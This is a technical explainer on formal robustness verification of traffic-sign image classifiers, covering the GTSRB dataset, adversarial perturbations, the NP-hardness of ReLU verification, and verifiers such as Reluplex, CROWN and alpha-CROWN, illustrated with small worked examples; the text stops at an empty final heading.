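# Formal robustness verification of traffic-sign classifiers: methods and limits of scale

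## Traffic-sign classifiers and what a robustness proof states

Formal robustness verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves on every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tested. For a traffic-sign classifier, the set usually contains a photograph of a sign and every image that differs from it by no more than a small amount. A proof establishes that the network gives all of these images the same label. Interest in such proofs grew after researchers found in the 2010s that image classifiers with excellent test scores can switch labels after changes too small for a person to notice. Programs that search for these proofs are called verifiers, and their developers have compared them in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020.

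### The classifier and its images

The network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 48 × 48 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 6,912 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function f that turns this list, x, into 43 scores, one for each kind of sign in the standard German dataset. The label is the class with the highest score.

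Many of the layers that compute these scores are convolutions. A convolution slides one small grid of weights across the image, multiplies the weights by the values beneath them at each position, and adds up the products, so that the same grid picks out the same edge or curve wherever it lies. Between such linear steps stands an activation function, most often the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, write a plain ReLU network as a chain of two alternating steps:

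ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, then zᵢ₊₁ = ReLU(ẑᵢ₊₁)

The chain starts from z₁ = x, and the last ẑ holds the scores. Training sets the weights W and the offsets b. A convolution fits the same form, with many zeros and repeated entries in W. The ReLUs make verification difficult. Without them, the chain would reduce to a single linear function, and a one-line formula would give its worst case.

There are 43 scores because the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 43 classes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of daytime video that they recorded on German roads in 2010, as they describe in *Man vs. Computer*. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs, dropped the rare classes and the short sequences, and kept 30 evenly spaced images from the car's approach to each remaining sign. The usual split has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images.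 All the images of one physical sign stay on the same side of the split, so the test set holds only about 421 different signs. Thirty images of one sign are far from thirty independent trials, which matters for every percentage computed on the test set, whether of accuracy or of proved robustness.

In the competition that launched the dataset, a committee of convolutional networks labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.84% for the average human participant. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, in images so over-exposed that the yellow centre had mostly disappeared.

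Each GTSRB image contains one sign with a border of about 10% around it, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which publishes the data. The crops range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels, and software scales them to the fixed size the network accepts. In a car, a detector has to locate the sign before a classifier can label it. The institute has a separate dataset for detection, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, with 900 full road scenes that each contain zero to six signs between 16 and 128 pixels across. A robustness proof for the classifier assumes that the crop has already been made. If the detector misses the sign, the proof does not apply, and if it shifts the crop by a few pixels, the resulting image will normally lie outside the set that the proof covers.

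### Adversarial examples, the margin and local robustness

An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of a correctly classified image that gets a different label. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on GTSRB and searched for changes to the test images that would cause misclassification, allowing each pixel to change independently within a fixed limit. For the more accurate network, which labelled 99.0% of the unaltered images correctly, virtually no image withstood the search. For the smaller network, which had 97.4% accuracy, about half did. Both networks scored at least 93.9% for robustness to random Gaussian noise. The noise and the searched changes were not matched in strength, so the size of the gap can't be interpreted exactly, but it is large enough to show that robustness to noise is a poor guide to worst-case robustness.

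A worst-case proof requires a precise set of allowed changes. The most common choice uses the ℓ∞ norm, where ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest difference between x′ and x in any single pixel value. The ℓ∞ ball around x contains every x′ for which this difference is at most ε, the perturbation radius. This ball is a box, because each pixel value can vary independently from ε below its original value to ε above it. Cameras usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a radius of 1/255 allows each value to move one step up or down. For a 48 × 48 colour image, this permits up to 3⁶⁹¹² different images, a number with 3,298 digits, which is far too many to test one by one.

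The second ingredient is the margin, the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max f_j(x′), where the maximum runs over all classes j ≠ y

While the margin is positive, the label is right. Local robustness of the network at x, with radius ε, is then the statement

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: m(x′) > 0.

An image that the network misclassifies fails the robustness condition, since its margin is not positive even before it is altered. Li and colleagues recast this condition, which covers a vast number of images, as a minimisation problem for each wrong class: find the smallest lead that the correct class has over it anywhere in the ball. Each GTSRB image has 42 wrong classes and so 42 such problems, and the network is robust at that image exactly when all 42 minima are positive.

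If the property holds at one radius, it also holds at every smaller one. Each correctly classified image therefore has a threshold radius above which the property fails, which Bosman, Berger and colleagues call the critical ε in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They search for it with a variant of binary search, querying a verifier repeatedly. For convolutional networks on GTSRB, however, exact verification required too much computation for them to reliably determine how the critical ε varies between images.

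A robustness proof covers only one photograph and its box, so the next frame of the same sign needs its own proof. The box contains a great many speckled images that no camera would ever record. It excludes most images in which the sign is tilted by a few degrees or carries a sticker, because such changes move some pixel values by far more than a typical ε. Attacks on physical signs exploit these changes. Berghoff and colleagues warn that a proof covering only pixel changes can give a false sense of security, and judging by the definition alone, they are right.

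### Proved, falsified or timed out

A verifier needs the property in a standard form. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give the usual form, which consists of a condition on the input, a condition that describes unsafe output, and the question of whether any input that meets the first produces an output that meets the second. For a sign classifier, the input condition is the box around the image, and the output is unsafe if at least one of the 42 wrong classes scores as high as the correct one. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) add a time limit and call the network, property and limit together an instance. The competition's traffic-sign instances each allow 480 seconds and use binarised networks, which have weights or activations restricted to −1 and +1.

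The verifier may report that no unsafe input exists, which proves the property. It may return an input from the box that gets another label, which falsifies the property. Or it may run out of time, or give up and report "unknown". A timeout does not show whether the network is robust at that image, only that this program did not finish on this hardware.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, and the competition's organisers do so. A claimed proof has no equally quick check, so trust in it depends largely on whether the verifier is sound. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls a proof method sound "if every statement it can prove is indeed true". A verifier is complete if it settles every query, given unlimited time. Neither property is worth much alone, since a program that reports "unknown" for every image is sound, and one that declares every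 image robust settles every query but can be wrong.

Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. Li and colleagues point out that when one of them fails to prove a property, either the network is not robust at that image or the method is too coarse to show that it is. A complete verifier can also leave the question undecided if it reaches its time limit.

Researchers score a whole network by its certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a given radius. The measure includes correctness because a network that labels every image "stop" is robust at any radius but useless for driving. Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, which matters when comparing networks. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a convolutional network and a wider version of it, both trained to be easy to verify, on CIFAR-10, a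 collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used a radius of 2/255 and gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image.

| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Certified plus timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

Anywhere from none to all of the images that timed out could be robust, so the true share of correct and robust images lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the second. The first network has the higher certified share, but either could be more robust because the ranges overlap.

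### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack is a program that searches for adversarial examples. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in the box and computes how the margin changes with each pixel value. It takes a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, moves any value that has left the box back to the edge, and repeats. The search is often run from many random starting points. If the margin drops below zero, the attack has falsified the property. Verifiers often run an attack first because attacks are fast.

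Suppose the attack finds nothing. It has then visited some finite number of images, and the lowest margin among them is an upper limit on the true minimum. Robustness needs a lower limit, and no amount of searching supplies one. A function of a single input t between −1 and 1 makes the danger concrete:

m(t) = 1 − 2·ReLU(1 − 100·|t − 0.5|)

A network with three ReLUs can compute this margin, using two of them for the absolute value. The margin equals 1 almost everywhere but drops to −1 at t = 0.5. It is negative only on a stretch of length 0.01, half a percent of the range. A hundred random samples all miss that stretch about 61% of the time. A gradient attack that starts at t = 0 also misses it, because the function is flat there and its gradient is zero. An image has thousands of inputs instead of one, which leaves far more room for such a dip to go undetected.

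Researchers have deliberately built networks of this kind. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a set of test problems with planted counterexamples; its designers trained the networks to be robust nearly everywhere else, so that attacks would be unlikely to find the planted inputs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran a new version with 60 instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that relies on PGD to find counterexamples, falsified none of them, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, falsified 45. Because the designers chose these problems to defeat attacks, the result is weak evidence of how often PGD misses counterexamples on an ordinary sign classifier, but it shows that a failed attack is not a proof of robustness. One entrant, SobolBox, reports properties as holding when its search finds no violation, and its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

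### An example network, and the evidence to come

Real sign classifiers are too large to work through by hand, so the explanations of method in later sections share one tiny network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

Its margin is

m = 2.5 − ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂)

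The constant 2.5 can be read as the fixed score of the correct class, and the sum of the two ReLUs as the score of its only rival. At the centre, both neurons are zero and the margin m is 2.5. At (0.5, 0), both equal 0.5 and the margin is 1.5. A robustness proof must show that m stays positive over the whole square.

There are several kinds of evidence about full-sized networks. Mathematical theory establishes how fast the work of verification can grow with network size in the worst case, but not how long a particular sign classifier will take. Controlled experiments and competitions measure verification time for the networks and under the time limits their organisers chose. Those networks include vision transformers, which relate patches of an image to one another through an operation called attention. Random sampling yields certificates for networks that exact methods cannot handle, but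 with a small probability of error. Trials with moving cameras, bad weather and stickers show how closely the mathematical set of changes resembles what happens to a sign on a road. Testing verifiers on problems with known answers can expose programs that report proofs of false statements.

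## Why exact verification takes exponential time

The example network is small enough to solve exactly by hand, and in principle the same method works for any ReLU network. The method divides the input square into regions where the margin is linear and finds the smallest margin in each. But the number of regions can double with each added neuron.

### One linear programme for each on/off pattern

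A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative. If we fix in advance which ReLUs are on and which are off, each one either copies its input or outputs zero, and the lead of the correct class over any one rival becomes a linear function of the pixel values. This choice also restricts the images, because a neuron can be on only if its input is at least zero, which is a linear inequality. Minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities is called a linear programme. Computers solve linear programmes in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Sälzer and Lange (2021) use this step in part of their analysis of verification in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

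In the example, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2, so each neuron can be on or off. The square's two diagonals divide it into four triangles, one for each on/off pattern.

| h₁ | h₂ | Triangle | Margin there | Smallest margin | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | the whole edge x₁ = 1 |
| on | off | top | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| off | on | bottom | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
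| off | off | left | 2.5 | 2.5 | everywhere |

The smallest margin in the square is 0.5, which is positive, so the network is robust. If the constant had been 1.9 instead of 2.5, the first row would have given a margin of −0.1, and the method would have found a counterexample at (1, 0).

A neuron is unstable if it is on for some inputs in the box and off for others. A stable neuron has the same state throughout the box and adds no cases, but n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. A verifier that solved one linear programme per pattern, at a million a second, would take more than 36,000 years to go through every pattern of 60 unstable neurons.

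Some on/off patterns may be impossible. With two inputs, ten neurons in a single layer correspond to ten lines across a plane. These lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns can occur. With an image's 6,912 inputs, however, the first few thousand neurons can in principle produce every pattern.

### The same cases as a mixed-integer programme

Verifiers can use mixed-integer programming instead of listing the patterns one by one. A mixed-integer programme is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers existed long before anyone verified neural networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) applied the technique to robustness in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. According to Ladner and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team still uses their formulation on smaller networks.

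The encoding gives each ReLU one variable, z, that must be 0 or 1. In the version that Sälzer and Lange (2022) set out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, an extended version of their earlier paper, a ReLU with input h and output y becomes

h = y − s, with y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M⁺(1 − z), s ≤ M⁻z and z ∈ {0, 1}

Here s is a helper variable, and M⁺ and M⁻ are constants large enough that h always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. For h₁ in the example, both constants can be 2. Setting z = 0 forces s to zero, which leaves y = h, so the neuron is on. Setting z = 1 forces y to zero, which leaves s = −h, so the neuron is off. The box around an image guarantees that suitable constants exist, though they might not exist if the inputs were unlimited.

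A solver usually begins by letting z take fractional values, which turns the problem back into a single linear programme. Its solution gives only a lower bound on the true minimum, because the constraints now allow outputs that a real ReLU can't produce. With h₁ = 0 and z = ½, for example, they permit y = 1 instead of 0. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver picks a z, solves the problem with z fixed at 0 and again at 1, and repeats. In the worst case, the number of cases it visits is exponential in n.

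An early test showed how much solving time depends on that second stage. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave the commercial solver Gurobi eight simple queries about aircraft-control networks, with a four-hour limit for each. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Its logs indicated that it had to split into cases only on the five that timed out.

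### Reluplex: splitting only when repairs fail

Katz and colleagues ran that test to compare Gurobi with their own verifier, Reluplex, which answered all eight queries, the slowest in 93 seconds. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes. Simplex gives every variable a value that satisfies the equations, then repairs any values outside their permitted limits one at a time. Reluplex also stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, whose values need not match the ReLU function until the algorithm repairs them.

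One worked example is a network with a single input t and two hidden neurons, which receive t and −t. The output is the sum of the two ReLUs. The query is whether some t between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. All values start at zero, so the network's output is too low. Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and to keep the equations true it also raises the output of the first ReLU to 0.5.
2. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.5, which is impossible. Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
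3. The equations then require t = 0.5 and give the second ReLU an input of −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be.

Every value is now consistent, and t = 0.5 satisfies the query. Reluplex found this solution without splitting into cases, whereas listing the patterns could have required checking up to four.

When Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits on that ReLU, assuming first that it is on and then that it is off. Each assumption narrows the range of other variables, which can determine whether other ReLUs are on or off without another split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs determined all the rest. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it, so if the fifth of eight nested splits is responsible, it abandons the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

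The main test of Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Three hundred ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The slowest single-network query that Reluplex completed needed 548,496 splits, nested at most 50 deep. Lazy splitting therefore eliminated almost all of the patterns, but the proof still took 180,288 seconds, or just over two days, and another query did not finish.

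### A logic problem disguised as a network

Probably no algorithm can avoid exponential time on every network, because verification belongs to a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is unproven.

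A classic NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three statements with "or", for example

(p or q or not r) and (not p or r or s)

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues showed how to translate such a formula into a ReLU network, so that finding a particular kind of input to the network solves the formula. Their building blocks also inspired SAT ReLU, a set of test problems in the 2026 competition.

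The translation represents true as 1 and false as 0, so "not r" becomes 1 − r. One ReLU detects whether a clause fails. For the first clause above it computes

ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) = ReLU(r − p − q)

This is 1 for the only combination that makes the clause false (p and q false, r true) and 0 for the other seven.

The difficulty is that inputs to a network can be fractions, and a box cannot exclude them. Two more ReLUs for each variable deal with this. The sum ReLU(½ − p) + ReLU(p − ½) is the distance of p from ½, and between 0 and 1 it reaches its maximum, ½, only at the two ends. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, all the pieces fit into a single margin:

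m = v/2 − (the sum of the v distances from ½) + (the sum of the c clause detectors)

Every input in the box ranges from 0 to 1, so the box is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point where all inputs equal ½. Inside it, v/2 minus the sum of the inputs' distances from ½ is never negative, and it is zero only when every input is 0 or 1. The clause detectors are never negative either, and at 0/1 inputs they are all zero only when every clause is true. The margin is therefore zero at the solutions of the formula and positive everywhere else, so the network is locally robust exactly when the formula has no solution.

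This is Sälzer and Lange's single-layer construction, rewritten as a margin. It has c + 2v hidden neurons, the same number as the networks in SAT ReLU, which use two outputs to check the clauses and the fractions separately. Writing down the network takes little time, so a verifier that answered all such queries in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

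The NP-complete problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists. If one does, the counterexample itself is short evidence for "yes". Robustness is the "no" answer, and complexity theorists expect that "no" answers to NP-complete problems do not always have short evidence. This suggests that some proofs of robustness will be very long as well as hard to find.

### Repairs and stronger versions

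Sälzer and Lange found and closed two gaps in Katz and colleagues' original argument without changing its conclusion. To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues used the input as evidence, but an input is a list of real numbers, and they gave no limit on how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which takes one bit per ReLU and which a computer can check by solving a linear programme. The standard theory of linear programmes also provides the missing limit on the digits.

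The other gap was in the device for excluding fractions. Katz and colleagues chose a small number δ, computed ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ), and required the result to lie between 0 and δ. Every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, although they believed that only values close to 0 or 1 would. If every variable is ½, the three statements in each clause add up to 1.5, so each clause counts as true and every formula appears to have a solution. Katz and colleagues repaired the device in a later version of their paper, and Sälzer and Lange replaced it with the distance from ½ used above.

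They also showed that verification is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It stays NP-complete when every weight and offset is either zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number. If the conditions on inputs and outputs may be any linear inequalities, two values, −c and c, are enough. The theorem does not apply directly to the binarised traffic-sign networks in the competition, which have a different activation function, but it gives no reason to expect that restricting weights to −1 and +1 makes verification easy.

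Sälzer and Lange prove that, for any fixed limit on the number of ReLUs, verification takes only polynomial time, however many inputs and weights the network has. This follows from the argument at the start of this section, because a fixed number of ReLUs has a fixed number of patterns, and checking each pattern takes one linear programme.

Approximate verification is also hard in general. Li and colleagues report a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could prove. Suppose that an image's critical ε, the radius at which its robustness ends, is 4/255. A method that always proved at least half of the critical ε would guarantee 2/255, which might be good enough, but under the same assumption no polynomial-time method can do this for every network. Fast methods may still do well on many networks.

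### How hard are the networks people actually verify?

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases in a family of problems that grows without limit, and networks are not trained to encode logic problems. P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, but exact verification might still be possible in less than exponential time. The known complete methods do take exponential time in the worst case, which Li and colleagues give as growing as 2 to the power of the number of neurons.

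The SAT ReLU results show that verifiers can solve some instances of the construction used in the hardness proof. The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, each with between 2 and 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses, so the largest networks can have 700 hidden neurons. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, settled all 100 correctly, with a time limit that averaged about 100 seconds per instance. This does not contradict the theorem, because the formulas are random and 100 variables is a small number by the standards of dedicated 3-SAT solvers.

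Two other tools, NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, found a counterexample for all 50 formulas with solutions but proved none of the other 50. A proof has to account for every case, while a search for a counterexample can stop as soon as it finds one.

Progress on ACAS Xu has been even more striking. The competition uses 186 queries about these networks. Verifying them originally took from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186, proving 139 properties and falsifying 47. All three ran on machines with graphics processors, so better hardware probably accounts for part of the gain.

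Sign classifiers have too many inputs for the splitting strategy that works on ACAS Xu networks. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input box into small pieces, in which many neurons become stable. PyRAT uses this strategy on small problems. Halving each side of a five-dimensional box produces 32 pieces, but doing the same to the box around a 48 × 48 colour image produces 2⁶⁹¹² pieces.

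### Unstable neurons and parameters

The number of parameters (weights and offsets), the usual measure of a network's size, is a poor guide to how long exact verification takes, because the cases to consider come from the ReLUs. Suppose a convolutional layer applies 32 small grids, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, at every position of a 48 × 48 image. It has only 896 parameters but feeds 73,728 ReLUs. If a final linear layer connects those ReLUs directly to the 43 scores, it adds more than three million weights but no further cases.

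The number of ReLUs sets only an upper limit on the number of cases, because stable ReLUs do not need to be split. In the example network, if the weights stay the same but the centre of the box moves to (0.5, 0) and its radius shrinks to 0.2, both h₁ and h₂ range from 0.1 to 0.9. Both neurons are then always on, so the number of cases falls from four to one, and a single linear programme gives the smallest margin, 1.1.

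Katz and colleagues observed a similar effect when they tested the robustness of one ACAS Xu network around several inputs at five radii. The verification times for one input, around which the network proved robust at all five radii, were as follows.

| Radius | Time for the proof |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 s |
| 0.025 | 221 s |
| 0.05 | 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | 14,560 s |

A tenfold increase in the radius made the proof about 2,400 times slower on the same network. A larger box widens the range of every neuron's input, so more neurons become unstable. It also reduces the smallest margin, which makes the proof harder, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. A larger radius does not always increase the solving time, however. At another input, Reluplex needed 609 seconds to prove robustness at radius 0.025 but only 24 seconds to find a counterexample at 0.05.

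A program called Relusplitter comes closer to isolating the effect by rewriting a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the output stays exactly the same. Its developers use it to generate harder test problems for the competition. For example, if the input z of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is always on and outputs z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. Because the rewrite changes neither the function nor its smallest margin, any extra work comes from the way the network is written.

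The competition also included networks of very different sizes. If SuperSimple's opening attack fails, it tries to prove the property by calculating bounds, without splitting into cases. It solved 149 of 150 instances on a set of malware classifiers with between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters, but only 92 of 186 on the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. The smaller networks needed case splitting far more often, although the comparison is indirect because Ladner and colleagues do not report how many neurons were unstable in either set.

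Even the number of unstable neurons predicts verification time only roughly. Some unstable neurons hardly affect the margin, and one well-chosen split can stabilise many others, as often happened with Reluplex. The count is also only meaningful for activation functions made of a few straight pieces. The softmax function in a vision transformer is curved, so no finite list of on/off patterns describes it exactly.

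## Proving robustness with bounds

An exact verifier finds the smallest margin in the box, but a robustness proof needs only a positive lower bound, which is a number above zero that is provably no larger than any margin in the box. A bound of 0.01 proves robustness just as well as a bound of 5. On large networks, computing a lower bound is far faster than exact verification because the program doesn't have to go through the on/off patterns one by one.

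A negative lower bound doesn't show whether a network is robust, because the smallest margin could still be positive or negative. The example network is robust, with a smallest margin of 0.5, but several of the methods below give it a lower bound of −0.5. They would give the same bound to a network whose margin was 0.5 − x₁, which fails at x₁ = 1. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false negative" for a robust image that a method fails to prove robust.

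Most of these methods obtain their bounds from a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others. The minimum over this set can't be higher than the minimum over the true set of outputs, so the bound is sound. The methods differ in how much they add to the true set.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method gives every neuron a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and works forward from the pixels. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, it takes the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. If c holds the midpoints of a layer's intervals and r their half-widths, a linear step turns them into

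c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval from l to u into the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

In the example, x₁ and x₂ both have midpoint 0 and half-width 1, so h₁ and h₂ each range from −2 to 2 and their ReLUs range from 0 to 2. The lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

Each of those intervals is exact, but combining them introduces error because they omit the relations between neurons. Within the square, h₁ equals 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ equals 2 only at (1, −1), so they never both equal 2. Intervals lose precision even when no neuron is unstable. In the smaller box around (0.5, 0) with radius 0.2, both neurons are always on and the smallest margin is 1.1, but the interval bound is only 2.5 − 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.7.

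An interval pass multiplies each weight matrix by two vectors, so it takes about twice as much computation as classifying one image. Li and colleagues give the computation as proportional to lw² for a network with l layers of w neurons each. Intervals are usually too loose to prove much about an ordinarily trained network, but they are useful for training networks that are easy to verify.

### The triangle relaxation

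A tighter approach keeps the linear steps exact and relaxes only the ReLUs. Suppose an unstable ReLU has input h between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and output y. The true pairs (h, y) lie on a bent line that runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The triangle relaxation fills in the triangle with those three corners:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ h and y ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the bent line. A region is convex if it includes the straight segment between any two of its points. Mixed-integer solvers use the same triangle, because the encoding in the previous section reduces to it when z may be fractional and the constants are M⁺ = u and M⁻ = −l.

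All three conditions are linear inequalities, so minimising the margin becomes a single linear programme, however many neurons are unstable. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, and the upper edge of each triangle is y ≤ h/2 + 1. The linear programme gives a minimum margin of −0.5, at (1, 0) among other points. There both neurons have input 1, and the triangles allow both outputs to be 1.5, although a real ReLU would output 1. Running the network at (1, 0) gives a margin of 0.5, so the point is not a counterexample.

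The triangles depend on the limits l and u, so the verifier must first find these for every hidden neuron. Finding the tightest limits the relaxation allows takes two more linear programmes per neuron. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that practical networks can have millions of neurons, and therefore millions of such programmes.

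### Working backwards from the margin

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, avoids the linear programme altogether. DeepPoly, which another group developed separately, is mathematically identical, according to Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. Both methods bound each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

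αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1, because αh is at most h when h is positive and at most 0 when h is negative.

1. It writes the lead of the correct class over one rival as a linear function of the last layer's ReLU outputs.
2. It replaces each unstable ReLU with a line. If the output has a negative coefficient, a larger output would lower the margin, so the verifier uses the upper line. If the coefficient is positive, it uses the lower line. For a stable ReLU, it substitutes h or 0, which is exact.
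3. It replaces each h with the weighted sum that defines it and collects terms, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it reaches the pixels.

The result is a linear function a·x + b that lies below the margin everywhere in the box. Its minimum over a box of radius ε around the image x₀ is

a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

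because the worst change moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the function.

In the example, both ReLUs have coefficient −1, so both get the upper line:

m ≥ 2.5 − (h₁/2 + 1) − (h₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (h₁ + h₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁

In the last step x₂ cancels, because it enters h₁ with a plus sign and h₂ with a minus sign. Interval bounds can't use that cancellation. The minimum is −0.5, the same as in the linear programme.

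In a deeper network, the verifier also needs the bounds l and u for neurons in the later hidden layers. It finds them with the same procedure, treating each neuron as the output and working back to the pixels. The coefficients for a whole layer form a matrix with about w rows and w columns, and each step back multiplies it by another matrix of that size, so Li and colleagues give the amount of computation as lw³ instead of lw². With 1,000 neurons per layer, a backward pass for a whole layer takes on the order of a thousand times as much computation as an interval pass.

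CROWN still takes much less computation than exact verification. Zhang and colleagues computed a guaranteed radius for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, while Reluplex could take hours on a network with 300 neurons. CROWN also works for curved activation functions if straight lines can bound the curve from above and below between l and u.

Zonotopes are a close relative. A zonotope describes each neuron as a midpoint plus multiples of shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1, so that relations between neurons survive the linear steps. For an unstable ReLU, it uses two parallel lines, which amounts to giving the lower line the slope of the upper one, and adds a new unknown for the gap between them. In the example, with e₃ and e₄ as the new unknowns, the margin becomes

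m = 1.5 − x₁ − e₃/2 − e₄/2

which ranges from −0.5 to 3.5. The lower end matches CROWN's, but the upper end is looser, since CROWN with α = 0 finds the true maximum, 2.5. The pass costs lw³ as well. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, dropping the requirement that the lines be parallel increased the radius they could prove by up to 26%.

### Optimising the slopes

CROWN picks each α by a fixed rule, usually 1 if u is greater than −l and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. That isn't always the best choice for the margin. Take a network with one input t between −1 and 1 and the margin

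m(t) = 0.25 + ReLU(t) − t/2

This equals 0.25 + |t|/2, so its minimum is 0.25. Replacing the ReLU with αt gives a lower bound of 0.25 − |α − ½|. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives −0.25, which is too low to prove robustness, while α = ½ gives the exact minimum.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, search for good slopes by gradient ascent. Their method, now known as α-CROWN, computes how the bound changes with each α, adjusts all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound, clips them to the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop when the bound turns positive or time runs out. Each round takes roughly as much computation as one backward pass plus calculating the gradient, and graphics processors run both efficiently.

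If the limits l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear programme. But the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later ones. α-CROWN can adjust the slopes and limits together, and Xu and colleagues found that it could then beat a linear programme that used fixed limits. It does not improve the bound on the example network, because both ReLUs there lower the margin, so only the upper lines matter, and those have no slope to choose.

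### Joint constraints on several neurons

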